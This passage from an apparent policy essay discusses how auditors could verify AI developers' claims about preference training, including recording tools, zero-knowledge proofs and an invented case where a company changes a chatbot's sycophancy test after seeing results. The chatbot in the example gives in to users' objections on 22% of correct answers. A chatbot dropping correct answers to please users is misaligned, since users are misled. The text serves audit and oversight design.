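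*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead uses a program that records every update to the model during training and repeats a random 1% of them. The program has only a 1% chance of repeating any particular undeclared update, but a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of repeating at least one of 300 such updates. Recording lengthened training by at most 19% in runs spread across several processors, on models with up to 2 billion parameters. The method assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program. It covers only the training, so it can't show who judged the answers or what instructions the judges had.

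Developers could avoid handing over confidential material by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. These are still too slow for most training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would need about one and a half to three days of proving.

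Proving how a finished model performs takes much less computation. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer first commits to the model's weights by filing something like a fingerprint of them. The auditor chooses the test material afterwards, so the developer can't adapt the model to it. They estimate that proving the main parts of the calculation would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof confirms a test result but not how the developer achieved it.

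Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, similarly show how to prove that a score came from a particular reward model, and they tested their method on reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. They say the proof doesn't show that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. An auditor could use it to confirm that a developer hadn't swapped reward models, but would still have to test the reward model itself.

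Another way to protect confidential data is to run the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust. In the arrangement described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the auditor holds only fingerprints and learns from the cluster whether the training run passed. This avoids the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, but the two sides have to agree on who builds and guards the cluster.

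Undeclared variants are harder to detect, because even a complete record of one training run doesn't show whether there were others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposed chips that would account for all the computing they do, which could in principle rule out secret runs. This seems more promising for the large runs that create a base model than for preference training, because a developer with thousands of processors could easily hide a 40-hour run among its other work.

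Finally, the model that customers use might not be the one the auditor checked. Secure hardware can certify which model produced an answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for running models, offers customers this certification. For now, an auditor would have to compare answers from the model on those services with answers from the audited copy, and could miss a small difference.

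### An invented filing for a chatbot update

Suppose a company called Alder is planning an update to its chatbot. Alder's main test for sycophancy asks the chatbot 1,000 factual questions that it can answer correctly, then has a simulated user object to each answer. Half the objections are mild ("Are you sure?") and half are forceful ("That's wrong!"). On 2 March, before preference training starts, Alder could file either version of each entry below.

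| Entry | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guideline | The chatbot should be honest | It should keep a correct answer unless the user offers new evidence |
| Main test | We will evaluate sycophancy | It may abandon at most 15% of its 1,000 correct answers, counting all objections |
| Raters | Trained experts | 200 contractors from two vendors, each of whom passed a 50-question test. Fingerprint of instructions attached |
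| Prompts | A diverse mix | 60,000 prompts: half from users who agreed to share them, 30% on coding, 20% from vendors |
| Feedback | Human preferences | One choice between two answers per prompt, with no ties |
| Quality control | Rigorous checks | A second rater judges 10% of pairs. Alder discards batches with under 65% agreement and reports how many |
| Data lineage | Human and synthetic data | The current chatbot writes both answers. No AI judges |
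| Reward signals | Several measures of quality | Reward model 80%, automatic tests of code 20%. No thumbs-up ratings |
| Reward model | An industry-standard method | Bradley–Terry loss on individual judgements. Test on 2,000 new pairs, including 200 with a flattering wrong answer |
| Variants | We will choose the best candidate | At most six. Alder chooses by coding score and reports the main test for all six |
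| Changes since last release | Various improvements | New prompts and a retrained reward model. Same reward signals |

Alder files the checkable version, in which only the auditor can see the weights and the details of the reward model. On 6 April it files an amendment so that the main test counts only mild objections. Alder explains that forceful objections are rare in real conversations and states that nobody has seen any results. On 20 April it releases the update and announces that the chatbot gave in to only 9% of objections, well below the 15% limit.

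The auditor finds in Alder's test log that staff had run the original test on all six variants on 4 April, two days before the amendment. The released variant abandoned 45 of 500 correct answers after mild objections and 175 of 500 after forceful ones. The total was 220 of 1,000, or 22%, so the variant failed the test Alder had filed in March.

The auditor would flag that Alder changed its main test after seeing the results, that its amendment wrongly denied this, and that its announcement left out the original result. The reason for the change might still be sound, since forceful objections may be rare. Alder could defend its decision to release the model, but it should publish both figures and correct the amendment.

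The public could have seen from the filing's history that the test had changed, but would have needed the log to learn that the change came after the results. If Alder had filed the vague version, even the auditor could not have shown that Alder broke a commitment, because "We will evaluate sycophancy" is compatible with reporting 22%, 9% or the result of some other test.

### Revising a filing as the model changes

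Alder's update is simpler than most because it involves one round of training with a clear start. Developers who continually revise their models need a filing they can revise too. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a document for systems that keep learning from feedback. The document's six sections cover basic details, the system's goals, the people it affects, how it works, how the developer evaluates it and how the developer will maintain it.

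In the maintenance section, the developer sets a schedule for reviewing the report, lists events that would require an earlier update and keeps a dated log of changes. In the section on how the system works, the developer states whether it combined several reward terms and how it decided their relative scale. An honest account would have covered OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o's reward signals.

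Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's staff on a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve through user feedback. The report included questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline. This example shows that developers and outsiders can write such a report together, but it isn't evidence that the report made the chatbot safer or helped anyone find a fault.

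Reward Reports let each developer choose which events require a revised report. Auditing would work better if some of these events were set in advance, such as a new reward signal, a new source model or a change to a main test. A rule that applied only to "major" model updates would depend on the developer's guess about their effects, so it might not have covered OpenAI's April 2025 update, which the company expected to be fairly subtle.

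The developer could file its guidelines and rater instructions once, then record only what changes in each later round. If Alder added 5,000 coding prompts halfway through training, for example, it could record that in one dated line. A change to a main test should need more explanation, including whether anyone had seen results from the old test.

### Cost and gaming

Most of the entries record decisions a developer has to make anyway, so the main extra burdens are likely to be keeping records and paying for checks. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000. Having new raters rejudge 5% of the pairs would cost about $25,000 if the price per judgement stayed the same. Repeating preference training on a model the size of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter version is also cheap, but an auditor of a leading commercial model could probably repeat only small parts of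 the run.

Checking the documents also takes time. In medicine, reviewers needed about half an hour to check a manuscript for discrepancies with its registration, and an auditor of a training run would have to read code and logs as well. Auditors could save time by checking a few entries at random and looking more closely when one is wrong, as long as the developer can't predict which entries they will choose.

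Developers could also follow the rules in ways that defeat their purpose. A developer that files 50 main tests can announce only those its model passes, so it should name one main test for each important behaviour and report every result. Developers who know the test questions can train their models on them, which is a reason to publish what a test measures but keep the questions private.

A developer could also train the model first and file its "plan" afterwards, just as a researcher could with a quick AI experiment. A fingerprint proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that training hadn't already begun. Computing records would help, but the developer usually controls them. An auditor could avoid this problem for test scores by writing new questions after the developer has committed to a final model. The results would then be informative even if the developer filed the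 plan after training.
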